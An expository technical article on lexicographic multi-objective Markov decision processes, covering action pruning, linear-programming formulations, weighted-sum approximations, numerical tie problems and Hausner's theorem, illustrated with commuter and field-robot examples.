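# Lexicographic Ordering of Objectives in Markov Decision Processes: Methods and Assumptions

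## What does it mean to rank objectives in a Markov decision process?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, an agent observes the state of a system and chooses an action. The action brings a reward or a cost, and the system moves at random to a next state. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, list applications that range from lifts and water supplies to the treatment of patients. In the basic model, a single number per step measures how well things are going, but many tasks need more than one. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, give the example of a driver of a partly self-driving car who wants a short journey and little driving, two aims that can favour different roads.

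Lexicographic ordering is one way to settle such conflicts. It ranks outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. A lexicographic planner finds the best achievable result on the most important objective, then improves the next one as far as it can without giving up that result. According to Wray and colleagues, Mitten (1974) and Sobel (1975) studied ordered preferences over sequential decisions under the name ordinal dynamic programming, and Mouaddib (2004) applied a strict order to MDPs with several objectives.

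### States, policies and values

A finite MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$ and a cost $C(s,a)$. It is called "Markov" because the next state and the cost depend on the past only through the current state and action. *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) treats costs as negative rewards, so minimising cost is equivalent to maximising reward. The formulas below use costs.

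A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Puterman and Chan classify policies by whether they use only the current state or the whole history and, independently, by whether they specify a single action or draw one from a probability distribution. A stationary policy applies the same rule, based on the current state, at every step.

The value of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is the expected total cost of following it from there:

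$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, C(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, shrinks later costs and keeps the infinite sum finite. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a cost ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its face value. The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same expected total when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Writing $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for the lowest achievable values, the Bellman equation ties them together:

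$$V^*(s) = \min_a Q^*(s,a), \qquad Q^*(s,a) = C(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s').$$

The equation works because costs add up, so the best total from a state is the cost of one step plus the best total from wherever that step leads. Some deterministic stationary policy is therefore always optimal from every state, and planning does not require knowing where the agent will start. It also follows that a stationary policy is optimal from every state exactly when it uses only actions with the lowest $Q^*$ in each state. If two actions tie, a planner with one objective can choose either, while a lexicographic planner uses the lower-ranked objectives to choose between them.

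The stochastic shortest path problem (SSP) models planning problems that have a destination and no natural discount. The agent accumulates undiscounted costs until it reaches a goal state, where it stays at no further cost. A proper policy reaches the goal with probability one from every state. *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, assumes that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper stationary policy has infinite cost from at least one state. Under these assumptions (and with finitely many actions), the Bellman equation with $\gamma = 1$ has exactly one solution, repeated updating converges to it from any starting guess, and some proper policy is optimal.

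Without the assumption about improper policies, the Bellman equation can have many solutions, and the optimal plan may never reach the goal. Suppose a parked driver can drive to the goal at cost 5 or wait at cost 0. The Bellman equation is $V = \min(0 + V,\ 5)$, which every number up to 5 satisfies, and waiting forever has the lowest total cost. If waiting costs 1, the equation becomes $V = \min(1 + V,\ 5)$, whose only solution is 5, and the optimal plan is to drive to the goal. Both assumptions remain standard in recent robotics work such as *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026).

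### Three routes to work

With several objectives, each step brings a vector of costs $(C_1,\dots,C_k)$, and each policy has a vector of values $(V_1^{\pi},\dots,V_k^{\pi})$. Each component has its own Bellman equation, so evaluating a fixed policy is no harder than with a single objective. Choosing between policies is harder, because one policy can have a lower value than another for the first objective but a higher value for the second.

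Take a commuter with three routes, scored on expected minutes and on expected fatigue points. The town route needs manual driving throughout. It takes 20 minutes and 5 points to reach a level crossing. With probability one half the crossing is open, and the rest takes 5 minutes and 2 points; otherwise it is closed, and the rest takes 15 minutes and 6 points. The Q-values of this route at home are therefore

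$$Q_{\text{time}} = 20 + \tfrac12 \cdot 5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 15 = 30, \qquad Q_{\text{fatigue}} = 5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 6 = 9.$$

The ring road takes 40 minutes and 6 points. The motorway takes 45 minutes but only 1 point, because the car steers itself most of the way.

| Route | Time | Fatigue | Time + 2 × fatigue | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 30 | 9 | 48 | Strict ranking, time first |
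| Ring road | 40 | 6 | 52 | Fatigue of at most 6 |
| Motorway | 45 | 1 | 47 | Weighted sum |

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto optimal, and the set of such policies is the Pareto front. All three routes are Pareto optimal, since each faster route is also more tiring. A detour of 50 minutes and 7 points would not be, because the ring road is better on both objectives. Pareto optimality removes bad options but rarely leaves just one, so choosing a policy usually requires another criterion. *On Finding Compromise Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Perny and Weng, 2010) points out that in some MDPs the number of Pareto-optimal deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

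Scalarisation turns the vector into one number, usually by a weighted sum. If the commuter would accept two extra minutes to avoid one fatigue point, the sums are 48 for the town route, 52 for the ring road and 47 for the motorway, so the motorway wins. This is convenient because the planner can apply the weights to the objectives at each step and solve an ordinary MDP. However, the motorway wins only when a fatigue point is worth more than 1.875 minutes, and below that the town route wins. No weight selects the ring road, because it beats the town route only if a point is worth more than 3⅓ minutes and the motorway only if a point is worth less than one.

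A constrained MDP optimises one expected total and keeps the others within fixed limits. If the commuter must commit to one route, limiting expected fatigue to 6 rules out the town route, and the ring road is the faster of the two that remain. If they can instead choose at random each morning, taking the town route with probability 5/8 and the motorway with probability 3/8, expected fatigue is exactly 6 and expected time is about 35.6 minutes, over four minutes less than on the ring road. Random mixes of these two routes can also dominate the ring road, which is Pareto optimal only among deterministic policies. Whether random choice is acceptable depends on the application. Roijers and colleagues note that flipping a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate.

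A strict ranking with time first selects the town route, because 30 is less than 40 and 45. The 9 fatigue points play no part. With fatigue first, the same rule selects the motorway. Formally, a cost vector $u$ comes before $v$ in lexicographic order if, at the first position where they differ, $u$ has the smaller entry:

$$u <_{\text{lex}} v \iff \text{for some } j,\quad u_i = v_i \text{ for all } i < j \ \text{ and } \ u_j < v_j.$$

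Unlike Pareto dominance, this order can compare any two different vectors. Now suppose roadworks end and the ring road also takes 30 minutes. The two routes tie on time, so the commuter takes the ring road because it is less tiring. If it took 30.01 minutes, the commuter would have to go back through town, adding three fatigue points to save less than a second. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, accept that such an order suits only objectives that cannot be traded off, and that these may be less common in practice. Wray and colleagues find the strict order too rigid for many purposes and add slack, a permitted loss on the higher-ranked objective.

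Unlike a fixed limit, a ranking can be chosen without knowing in advance what is achievable. A fatigue limit of 0.5 rules out every route the commuter could take, while ranking fatigue first always leaves at least one. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason to encode safety requirements lexicographically. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the approaches on a path-planning problem in which risk is the portion of the path inside an unsafe region. Ranking risk first gives a path that avoids the region. In their illustration, a weighted penalty gives a shorter path that cuts through it. A limit on risk gives the safe path if it is set to zero, but can give the shorter one if it is set higher.

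### The two-stage problem

Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies, including those that use history or randomise, and let $s_0$ be the start state. For two costs, the lexicographic problem has two stages:

$$V_1^*(s_0) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi} V_1^{\pi}(s_0), \qquad \Pi_1 = \{\pi \in \Pi : V_1^{\pi}(s_0) = V_1^*(s_0)\},$$

$$\text{then find } \min_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V_2^{\pi}(s_0).$$

A third objective would be minimised over the members of $\Pi_1$ that are also optimal for the second, and so on down the list. The second stage is a constrained problem whose limit is the optimum of the first stage, so it always has a feasible policy. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (2022), prove that a proper optimal policy exists if the problem has a proper policy and every improper policy has infinite first cost from the start state. The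 second cost needs no such condition. It can be zero around a loop, as a penalty for hitting obstacles would be, because every policy in $\Pi_1$ has finite first cost and so cannot circle forever.

An objective can be a probability or a risk measure as well as an expected total. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) first maximises the probability of reaching a target, then minimises the expected number of steps to it among the policies that achieve that maximum. A commuter who worries about mornings when the crossing is closed and the town route takes 35 minutes and 11 fatigue points might rank a risk measure first instead of an average.

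The second stage matters only when $\Pi_1$ contains policies that differ on the second cost. With the original three routes, $\Pi_1$ contains only one choice of route, so the planner could drop fatigue from the model and get the same answer. Exact ties are unusual when the first cost is a measured quantity such as minutes or litres of fuel. They are more likely when it is a probability that several policies can raise to one, or a count of violations that several can keep at zero. In an illustration by Shakerinava and colleagues, safety ranks above reward. From one state, the agent gives up a high reward on the right because the left is safer. From another state on the same map, both directions are equally safe, so the agent goes right for the reward.

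"Optimal for the first objective" can also mean either optimal from the start, as in the formulas above, or optimal from every state. Skalse and colleagues and Miura and colleagues use the first meaning, and Wray and colleagues use the second. Suppose the motorway passes a service area where the commuter can drive on or stop for a coffee that takes ten minutes and changes nothing else. A policy that takes the town route never reaches the service area, so it is time-optimal from home whatever it prescribes there, but it is time-optimal from every state only if it prescribes driving on.

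For strictly ranked expected totals, the two definitions give the same pair of values from home. A policy with the lowest expected time from home must take a time-optimal action in every state it can reach, since a slower action in any of them would raise the average. The definitions therefore differ only in states the agent never visits.

Constrained MDPs lack this property. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by Csaba Szepesvári, gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. An agent on the left can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns +1 under the main reward and −1 under a second reward. An agent on the right must stay and earns +1 under both. The constraint is that the second reward must average at least zero. If the agent always starts on the left, it must never move. If it starts there with probability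 3/4, the best stationary policy moves with probability 1/3. If it starts there with probability 1/2 or less, the best policy always moves. The best behaviour on the left therefore depends on the probability of starting there.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that every finite, discounted MDP with lexicographically ordered rewards has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from all states at once, just as an ordinary MDP does. A planner can therefore optimize strictly ranked expected totals state by state, removing the actions that are not optimal for the first objective before considering the second.

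## How does a planner optimise one objective and then the next?

The usual method is action pruning. The planner solves the MDP for the first objective alone, then removes from each state every action whose Q-value falls short of the best one there. It solves the smaller MDP for the second objective, prunes again, and continues down the list. Wray and colleagues write the method for rewards instead of costs, so the best Q-value is the highest. If $A_1(s)$ is the full set of actions in state $s$, the rule after solving for objective $i$ is

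$$A_{i+1}(s) = \left\{a \in A_i(s) : Q_i^*(s,a) = \max_{a' \in A_i(s)} Q_i^*(s,a')\right\}.$$

Here $Q_i^*$ is the best Q-value for objective $i$ the agent can achieve with the actions in $A_i$. Wray and colleagues also allow slack and let the order differ between groups of states. With zero slack and a single order, their rule reduces to this one. At least one action remains in every state, so each pass is an ordinary planning problem, no larger than the one before.

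### A robot with two tasks

Suppose a field robot moves between a base, a pond and a ridge, collecting soil samples and taking photographs, with samples ranked first. Each trip between the base and the pond, in either direction, yields one sample. The robot can also stay at the pond, which yields six photographs per step but no samples. The trip from the base to the ridge yields nothing, but the robot then stays at the ridge permanently and collects two samples and four photographs per step. All moves are deterministic, and the discount factor is ½ for both rewards.

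| State | Action | Samples | Photos | Q-value for samples | Keep? | Q-value for photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Go to pond | 1 | 0 | 1 + ½ × 2 = 2 | Yes | 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 |
| Base | Go to ridge | 0 | 0 | 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 | Yes | 0 + ½ × 8 = 4 |
| Pond | Go to base | 1 | 0 | 1 + ½ × 2 = 2 | Yes | 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 |
| Pond | Stay | 0 | 6 | 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 | No | – |
| Ridge | Stay | 2 | 4 | 2 + ½ × 4 = 4 | Yes | 4 + ½ × 8 = 8 |

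For samples, the values are 2 at the base, 2 at the pond and 4 at the ridge. Shuttling between the base and the pond earns one sample per step, or 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 in total. Going to the ridge earns nothing at first and then half of 4, which is also 2. The two actions at the base tie, so the planner keeps both. At the pond, staying is worth only 1, so the planner removes it.

The planner then solves the remaining MDP for photographs. Only the base still has a choice of actions, and going to the ridge earns 4 photographs rather than 1. The final policy goes from the pond to the base and from the base to the ridge. Starting at the base, it earns 2 samples and 4 photographs.

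The planner must solve for photographs again after pruning. In the original MDP, the pond is worth 12 photographs because the robot could stay there forever. Going to the pond from the base would then seem to be worth 6, more than the 4 from the ridge. A planner that used these values to break the tie at the base would send the robot to the pond, where it must turn back to satisfy the sample objective. The robot would move back and forth between the base and the pond forever and take no photographs.

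### Why pruning is exact

Define the gap of an action as the loss from taking it once and then acting optimally for the first reward:

$$g_1(s,a) = V_1^*(s) - Q_1^*(s,a).$$

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly for the actions that survive pruning. Substituting the definition of $Q_1^*$ and rearranging gives the reward at step $t$ as

$$R_1(s_t,a_t) = V_1^*(s_t) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_1^*(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\right] - g_1(s_t,a_t).$$

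Now multiply by $\gamma^t$, add up over all steps and take the expectation under some policy $\pi$. The value subtracted at each step cancels the value added at the next, and discounting shrinks the last leftover term to zero. What remains is

$$V_1^*(s_0) - V_1^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t g_1(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

A policy's total shortfall is the expected discounted sum of the gaps of the actions it takes. If the robot goes from the base to the pond and stays there, every action after the first has a gap of 1. The discounted sum is ½ + ¼ + … = 1, which matches the policy earning one sample instead of two.

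No term in the sum is negative, so the shortfall is zero only if the policy never takes an action with a positive gap. A stationary policy that is optimal from every state must therefore use only zero-gap actions in every state, because any state could be the starting state. Conversely, a policy that uses only zero-gap actions has zero shortfall from every state.

The same formula holds for policies that randomise or use the history. Every policy in the pruned MDP is optimal for the first reward. Any other policy that is optimal for the first reward from the start state takes only actions that survive pruning in the situations it can reach, so its second reward cannot exceed that of the best policy in the pruned MDP. The second stage is therefore an ordinary single-reward MDP, and the same argument applies to the third and later objectives.

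Shakerinava and colleagues prove the result for any number of objectives in a somewhat more general model, where each objective can have its own discount factor and the second total can include a multiple of the first total still to come. This extra term causes no problem because all the policies left after the first pruning have the same first value from each state. The planner can treat that value as known and add the multiple of it to the second reward.

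With a fixed number of steps, the best action can depend on how much time is left, so the planner needs a separate set of surviving actions for each step. Li and Sun (2017), in *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference*, give an algorithm that begins with the last decision, prunes for each objective in order, and then moves back one step. Suppose the robot is at the base and there is no discounting:

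- With one step left, it should go to the pond, for one sample.
- With two steps left, both directions yield two samples, and the ridge is better because it also yields four photographs.
- With three steps left, the ridge yields four samples and the pond at most three, so there is no tie to break.

Li and Sun prove by backward induction that no policy beats the algorithm's result. Each backward step is valid because averaging over next states preserves lexicographic order. Suppose another policy's vector of future values is no better than the algorithm's in any possible next state. At the first objective where the two policies' vectors differ in any of these states, the other policy's value is never higher than the algorithm's, so its average vector is no better either.

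### The same problem as a linear program

A planner can also solve the problem without removing actions. The occupation measure $x(s,a)$ of a policy is the expected discounted number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value of any reward is then a weighted sum, $\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)R_i(s,a)$. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, the second stage becomes

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)R_2(s,a)$$

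$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a} x(s',a) - \gamma\sum_{s,a} T(s,a,s')\,x(s,a) = \mu(s') \ \text{ for every } s',$$

$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)R_1(s,a) = V_1^*.$$

The middle line makes the visits consistent, because the agent can be in a state only if it started there or moved there. The last line fixes the first value at its optimum, which the planner finds beforehand by maximising the first reward under the middle line alone. Each further objective adds another such constraint. Miura and colleagues use the same construction for stochastic shortest path problems, where $x(s,a)$ is the expected number of visits without discounting.

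For the robot starting at the base, the consistency constraints imply that

$$\text{total samples} = 2 - x(\text{pond},\text{stay}).$$

Fixing the total at 2 therefore prevents the robot from ever staying at the pond. In general, the shortfall formula becomes $V_1^* - V_1^{\pi} = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,g_1(s,a)$, so the last constraint forces $x(s,a)$ to be zero for every action that pruning would remove. The robot's program has a single solution, with $x = 1$ for going from the base to the ridge, $x = 1$ for staying at the ridge, and $x = 0$ for everything else. The second value is 4, as before.

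The geometry of the linear program is also why strict ranking never requires random choices, while a general constraint can. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (Mifrani and Noll, 2025) shows that the occupation measures of a finite-horizon problem form a polyhedron whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Fixing the first value at its maximum selects a face of that polyhedron, whose corners are also corners of the polyhedron. A limit below the maximum can cut through the interior and create new corners, which correspond to randomised policies.

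Li and Sun consider solving a sequence of constrained problems wasteful because each one searches the whole set of policies again. However, the program can concentrate on the start state. Miura and colleagues' method can skip states that no good policy would visit, while the pruning described above computes a best action for every state.

However, the solution may not specify a useful action elsewhere. To recover a policy, the planner divides $x(s,a)$ by its sum over all actions in state $s$. For the robot's pond, this is zero divided by zero. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) points out that the choice of action in such a state does not change the occupation measure. Mifrani and Noll assign the first action on the list. If that action is "stay", the policy is still optimal from the base, but a robot that ended up at the pond would never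 collect another sample.

To find a policy that is optimal from every state, a planner can give each state a positive starting weight. Every state then has a positive total, so the constraint on samples also rules out staying at the pond. The same policies are optimal whichever positive weights the planner uses.

### What the proof assumes

The proof requires each objective to be an expected total of rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Some other objectives can be converted into this form. For example, Li and Sun want to maximise several quantiles of the final outcome, such as the outcome that a policy reaches or exceeds in 90% of runs. A quantile is not an expected total, but the probability of ending in a sufficiently good state can be expressed as one by giving the agent a reward of 1 when it enters such a state. After an additional search for the best achievable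 quantiles, Li and Sun can rank these probabilities and prune as usual.

The sum of gaps must also account for the whole value, which discounting or a finite horizon ensures. Part of the argument also applies to the games in *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (2020), where an opponent chooses some of the moves and the objectives are to reach some states and avoid others. Removing the actions that are not lexicographically optimal leaves the value of these games unchanged too. However, keeping only optimal actions may not be enough to guarantee success. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues note that a model pruned for the probability of reaching a target can still contain loops that make no progress towards it.

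Finally, the planner needs the transition probabilities and rewards, and it must identify ties exactly, which is easy to get wrong even in a small model.

Suppose the robot collects three samples with probability ⅔ at each step on the ridge, so that the average is still 2. If the model stores the probability as 0.666, the average becomes 1.998 and the ridge is worth 3.996 samples. Going there from the base is then worth 1.998, while shuttling to the pond is still worth 2. The planner therefore removes the option of going to the ridge, and the robot shuttles forever. An error of less than 0.001 in one probability has reduced the value of the second objective from 4 photographs to none. Storing 0.667 would break the tie the other way and happen to give the right policy.

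Ties can disappear even when the model is exact. Value iteration starts from a guess and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, so it usually stops slightly short of the true values. After ten rounds starting from zero, the pond has a value of about 1.9980 samples and the ridge about 3.9961. The Q-values at the base are then 1.9990 for the pond and 1.9980 for the ridge. In exact arithmetic, each further round halves the difference but never removes it, so a planner that keeps only the action with the highest Q-value would discard the ridge however long it ran.

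The planner can fix this with a tolerance. If every computed value is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the computed Q-values of two tied actions differ by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$, so keeping every action within that distance of the best preserves all true ties. After ten rounds, $\varepsilon$ and the tolerance are both about 0.0039, since $\gamma$ is ½. This tolerance keeps the ridge and removes staying at the pond, whose gap from the best action is 1. In general, the tolerance separates ties from real differences if every non-zero gap is larger than $4\gamma\varepsilon$. Otherwise it may admit slightly worse actions, whose losses can add up over a run.

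The linear program is also sensitive to rounding. If rounding puts the target for samples at 2.0001, no policy can meet it and the program has no solution. If the planner instead requires at least 1.99 samples, the best policy goes to the pond with probability 0.01 and stays there, and otherwise goes to the ridge. It earns 4.02 photographs, which is close to the correct answer, but it is random and collects slightly fewer samples. When the probabilities and rewards are exact fractions, the planner can avoid tolerances by finding an optimal policy for the first reward, solving the linear equations for that policy's values in exact arithmetic, and comparing the resulting Q-values.

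### Where the idea came from

Ranking objectives at each stage of a decision comes from dynamic programming, which solves a multi-stage problem by working backwards from the last stage. Mitten's *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* (1974) replaced the usual numerical objective with preference relations and gave sufficient conditions for the backward procedure to remain optimal. Mitten intended it for interactive use, where a computer supplies information and the decision-maker supplies preferences. The procedure works for lexicographic order over expected totals because averaging preserves that order.

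Mitten's model had a finite horizon, and according to Wray and colleagues, Sobel (1975) extended it to infinite horizons. A later note, *Axioms and Examples Related to Ordinal Dynamic Programming*, generalised several of Sobel's results. In *Multiattribute Shortest Path Problems*, Henig (1994) traces such backward reasoning with general preferences to Brown and Strauch (1965). Henig also observes that none of these works checked whether the preferences they allowed could be represented by a value function.

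*Multi-objective decision-theoretic path planning* (Mouaddib, 2004) brought ordered preferences into robot path planning, though the form they take is less clear. It turns path planning with several objectives into an MDP with a vector of values, and treats a limited resource as another objective to minimise. The abstract describes two families of techniques for cases where a single number cannot easily express the planner's goals. One uses egalitarian social welfare, which generally means favouring the worst-off criterion. The other uses preferences and defines optimality in terms of preferred solutions.

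The journal version, Mouaddib (2012), calls the model a vector-valued MDP, or 2VMDP, and describes computing a policy that balances the criteria. It also reports experiments to support the claims that the method is feasible and has benefits over single-objective techniques.

Neither abstract mentions a lexicographic order or action pruning. Wray and colleagues describe the 2004 method as a strict lexicographic ordering, which carries some weight because Mouaddib is a co-author. Miura and colleagues give him the same credit, so it is reasonable to credit Mouaddib with using a strict order in MDPs. The abstracts do not establish that his planner removed actions state by state, and an egalitarian rule would compute something different, since the criterion that counts first can change from one policy to another.

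## Can a weighted sum of rewards do the same job?

Pruning takes one planning pass per objective and relies on recognising exact ties. A weighted sum with a very large weight on the first reward takes a single pass with an ordinary solver. In a finite discounted MDP with one fixed order of objectives, some finite weight always yields a lexicographically optimal policy, even though no weight reproduces the lexicographic ranking of all policies.

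### How large the weight must be

Suppose a planner maximises the single reward $wR_1 + R_2$, so that a policy $\pi$ is worth $wV_1^{\pi} + V_2^{\pi}$ from the start state. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest non-zero amount by which any of them falls short of $V_1^*$, and let $B$ be the difference between their highest and lowest second values. If $\pi$ falls short on the first reward and $\pi_L$ is lexicographically optimal, then

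$$\left(wV_1^{\pi_L} + V_2^{\pi_L}\right) - \left(wV_1^{\pi} + V_2^{\pi}\right) \;\ge\; w\Delta - B,$$

which is positive whenever $w > B/\Delta$. With such a weight, no policy that loses any of the first reward can maximise the sum. The remaining policies all have the same first value, so the sum selects the one with the highest second value, as the lexicographic order requires. Policies that randomise or use the history cannot do better, since an MDP with one reward always has a deterministic stationary optimum.

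The field robot from the previous section has three distinct plans when it starts at the base:

| Plan | Samples | Photos | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the ridge | 2 | 4 | $2w + 4$ |
| Shuttle between base and pond | 2 | 0 | $2w$ |
| Go to the pond and stay | 1 | 6 | $w + 6$ |

Here $B = 6$ and $\Delta = 1$, so any weight above 6 is enough. This bound is higher than necessary: from the base, going to the ridge already beats staying at the pond when $w$ exceeds 2. But a weight that works from the base may fail from other states. A robot that starts at the pond can stay there for 12 photographs and no samples, while the lexicographic policy earns 2 of each, so the robot leaves only if $w$ exceeds 5. With $w = 3$, the robot would go from the base to the ridge but would stay at the pond if it started there.

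The gaps $g_1(s,a)$ from the proof of pruning give the exact threshold for all states together. Let $V_2^L$ be the second value of the lexicographic policy, and $Q_2^L(s,a)$ the second value of taking action $a$ once and then following that policy. The lexicographic policy maximises the weighted sum from every state exactly when

$$w\,g_1(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_2^L(s,a) - V_2^L(s) \quad\text{for every pruned action } a \text{ in every state } s.$$

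The left side is the weighted loss from a single deviation, and the right side is the gain. For staying at the pond, the loss is 1 sample and the gain is $(6 + ½ × 2) - 2 = 5$ photographs, so the threshold is again 5.

With more than two objectives, each weight must be large enough to outweigh everything ranked below it, so the ratios between weights multiply. If each of four objectives needs a thousand times the weight of the next, the top weight is a billion times the lowest.

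### Why the bound is awkward in practice

$\Delta$ is unknown until the planner has solved the MDP for the first reward and compared the alternatives, and by then the planner has the Q-values it needs for pruning. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, similarly argue that approximating a lexicographic order with weights takes some prior knowledge of the highest achievable values. Pruning with estimated Q-values has a related difficulty, because the convergence proof of Skalse and colleagues for a learning agent needs a tolerance smaller than the smallest difference between Q-values, which they say the designer cannot generally determine in advance.

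The gap can also be tiny. Suppose the robot can take one extra photograph now but would then lose one sample a hundred steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lost sample is worth $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.000027, so the weight must exceed roughly 38,000. Rare events have the same effect, since a one-in-a-million chance of losing a sample creates a gap of at most a millionth. Very large weights cause numerical problems. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million leaves the number unchanged, so the second reward can be lost to rounding.

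A smaller weight has the advantage of tolerating small errors in the model. When the rounded probability of 0.666 made the ridge worth 1.998 samples instead of 2, pruning sent the robot shuttling forever. A weighted sum does the same only if $w$ exceeds $4/0.002 = 2{,}000$. With $w = 10$, the ridge is worth 23.98 and shuttling 20, so the robot still goes to the ridge. This helps if the 0.002 difference is a rounding error, but if the difference is real, the robot gives up some of its first objective, which the ranking was supposed to prevent.

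Weighted sums are faster to solve. In tests with two objectives on road maps of ten cities, the lexicographic algorithm of Wray and colleagues took 1.1 to 4.4 times as long as value iteration on a weighted sum, using the same processor.

A scalar reward need not be a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate show that a set of policies is exactly the set of optimal policies for some scalar reward if and only if it contains all the policies, and only those, that choose from a list of approved actions in each state. A suitable reward is 0 for approved actions and −1 for the rest. The policies that are lexicographically optimal from every state form such a set, where the approved actions are those that survive all the pruning. So a scalar reward with exactly the right optimal policies always exists, but the designer has to solve the lexicographic problem to write it down.

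### Ranking policies that are not optimal

Skalse and Abate mostly require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to have the right optimum. Algorithms in complex environments often stop at a suboptimal policy, and a reward that only gets the best policy right may rank the worse of two suboptimal policies higher. Skalse and Abate prove that, under this requirement, a single reward can express a multi-objective ranking only if a weighted sum of the objectives' rewards gives the same ranking. A single reward therefore cannot express a lexicographic ranking if at least two of the lexicographic rewards matter and rank policies in ways that are neither identical nor exactly opposite.

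The robot shows why. Suppose that at the base it goes to the ridge with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise goes to the pond and stays there. It collects $1 + \alpha$ samples on average. If $\alpha$ is 1, this policy ranks above shuttling because it collects as many samples and takes more photographs, but if $\alpha$ is even slightly below 1, it collects fewer than 2 samples and ranks below shuttling. A single reward cannot reproduce that jump, because the policy's expected total changes smoothly with $\alpha$. If always going to the ridge has a higher expected total than shuttling, then so does going there with any probability close enough to 1.

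With $w = 10$, the three plans are worth 24, 20 and 16. The random policy therefore has a higher weighted sum than shuttling whenever $\alpha$ exceeds ½, even though it may collect little more than 1.5 samples. A weight of 1,000 raises this threshold to about 0.996, but no weight raises it to 1.

### Continuity and Hausner's theorem

Expected utility theory gives the general reason. It describes preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that someone's preferences maximise the expected value of a single number exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

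- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if they like $p$ at least as much as $q$, and $q$ at least as much as $r$, they like $p$ at least as much as $r$.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two they prefer.
- Continuity: if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ at least as good as $r$, then some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$.

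Lexicographic preferences satisfy the first three axioms but violate continuity. For the robot, $p$ is the ridge, $q$ is shuttling and $r$ is staying at the pond. Every mixture of $p$ and $r$ is either better or worse than $q$.

Hausner (1954) characterised preferences without assuming the continuity axiom. As Shakerinava and colleagues state the theorem, preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence exactly when they maximise an expected vector of utilities in lexicographic order. A lexicographic order is therefore the only alternative to a single numerical utility for preferences that satisfy these three axioms. The theorem does not determine how many components the vector needs or what they mean.

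Shakerinava and colleagues settle both with a condition they call Safety First. Under this condition, one outcome is so bad that any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, and those outcomes are not all equally good, then no single utility can represent the preferences, but a vector of two can. A safe outcome has utility $(0, u)$, where $u$ is an ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome has utility $(-1, 0)$. The expected first component is then the probability of safety minus one.

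Suppose one plan is safe with probability 0.99 and worth 10 when safe, while another is safe with probability 0.991 and worth 1 when safe. Their expected utilities are $(-0.01,\ 9.9)$ and $(-0.009,\ 0.991)$, so the second plan ranks higher. Anyone who finds that choice absurd does not have Safety First preferences, and a finite weight on safety would model their preferences better.

To get from single outcomes to MDPs, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called memorylessness. Each event must either leave preferences over what follows unchanged or make all continuations equally good, as a terminal event does. A robot that wants exactly ten samples and then only photographs would violate it, because its preferences depend on what it has already collected. With this axiom, the utility of an event $e$ followed by a sequence $\tau$ takes the form

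$$u(e\cdot\tau) = r(e) + \Gamma(e)\,u(\tau),$$

where $r(e)$ is a vector of rewards and $\Gamma(e)$ is a matrix that plays the role of the discount factor. Its entries above the diagonal are zero, so lower-ranked utilities never feed into higher-ranked ones. In the Safety First case, the second component counts each reward in proportion to the probability that the rest of the run is safe. A reward of 3 followed by a future that is safe with probability 0.9 adds 2.7.

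The result described earlier, that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every state, is a theorem about this model. Its proof requires the diagonal entries of $\Gamma$ to be below 1. The Safety First model leaves the probability of safety undiscounted, so it does not meet this requirement and needs a separate argument.

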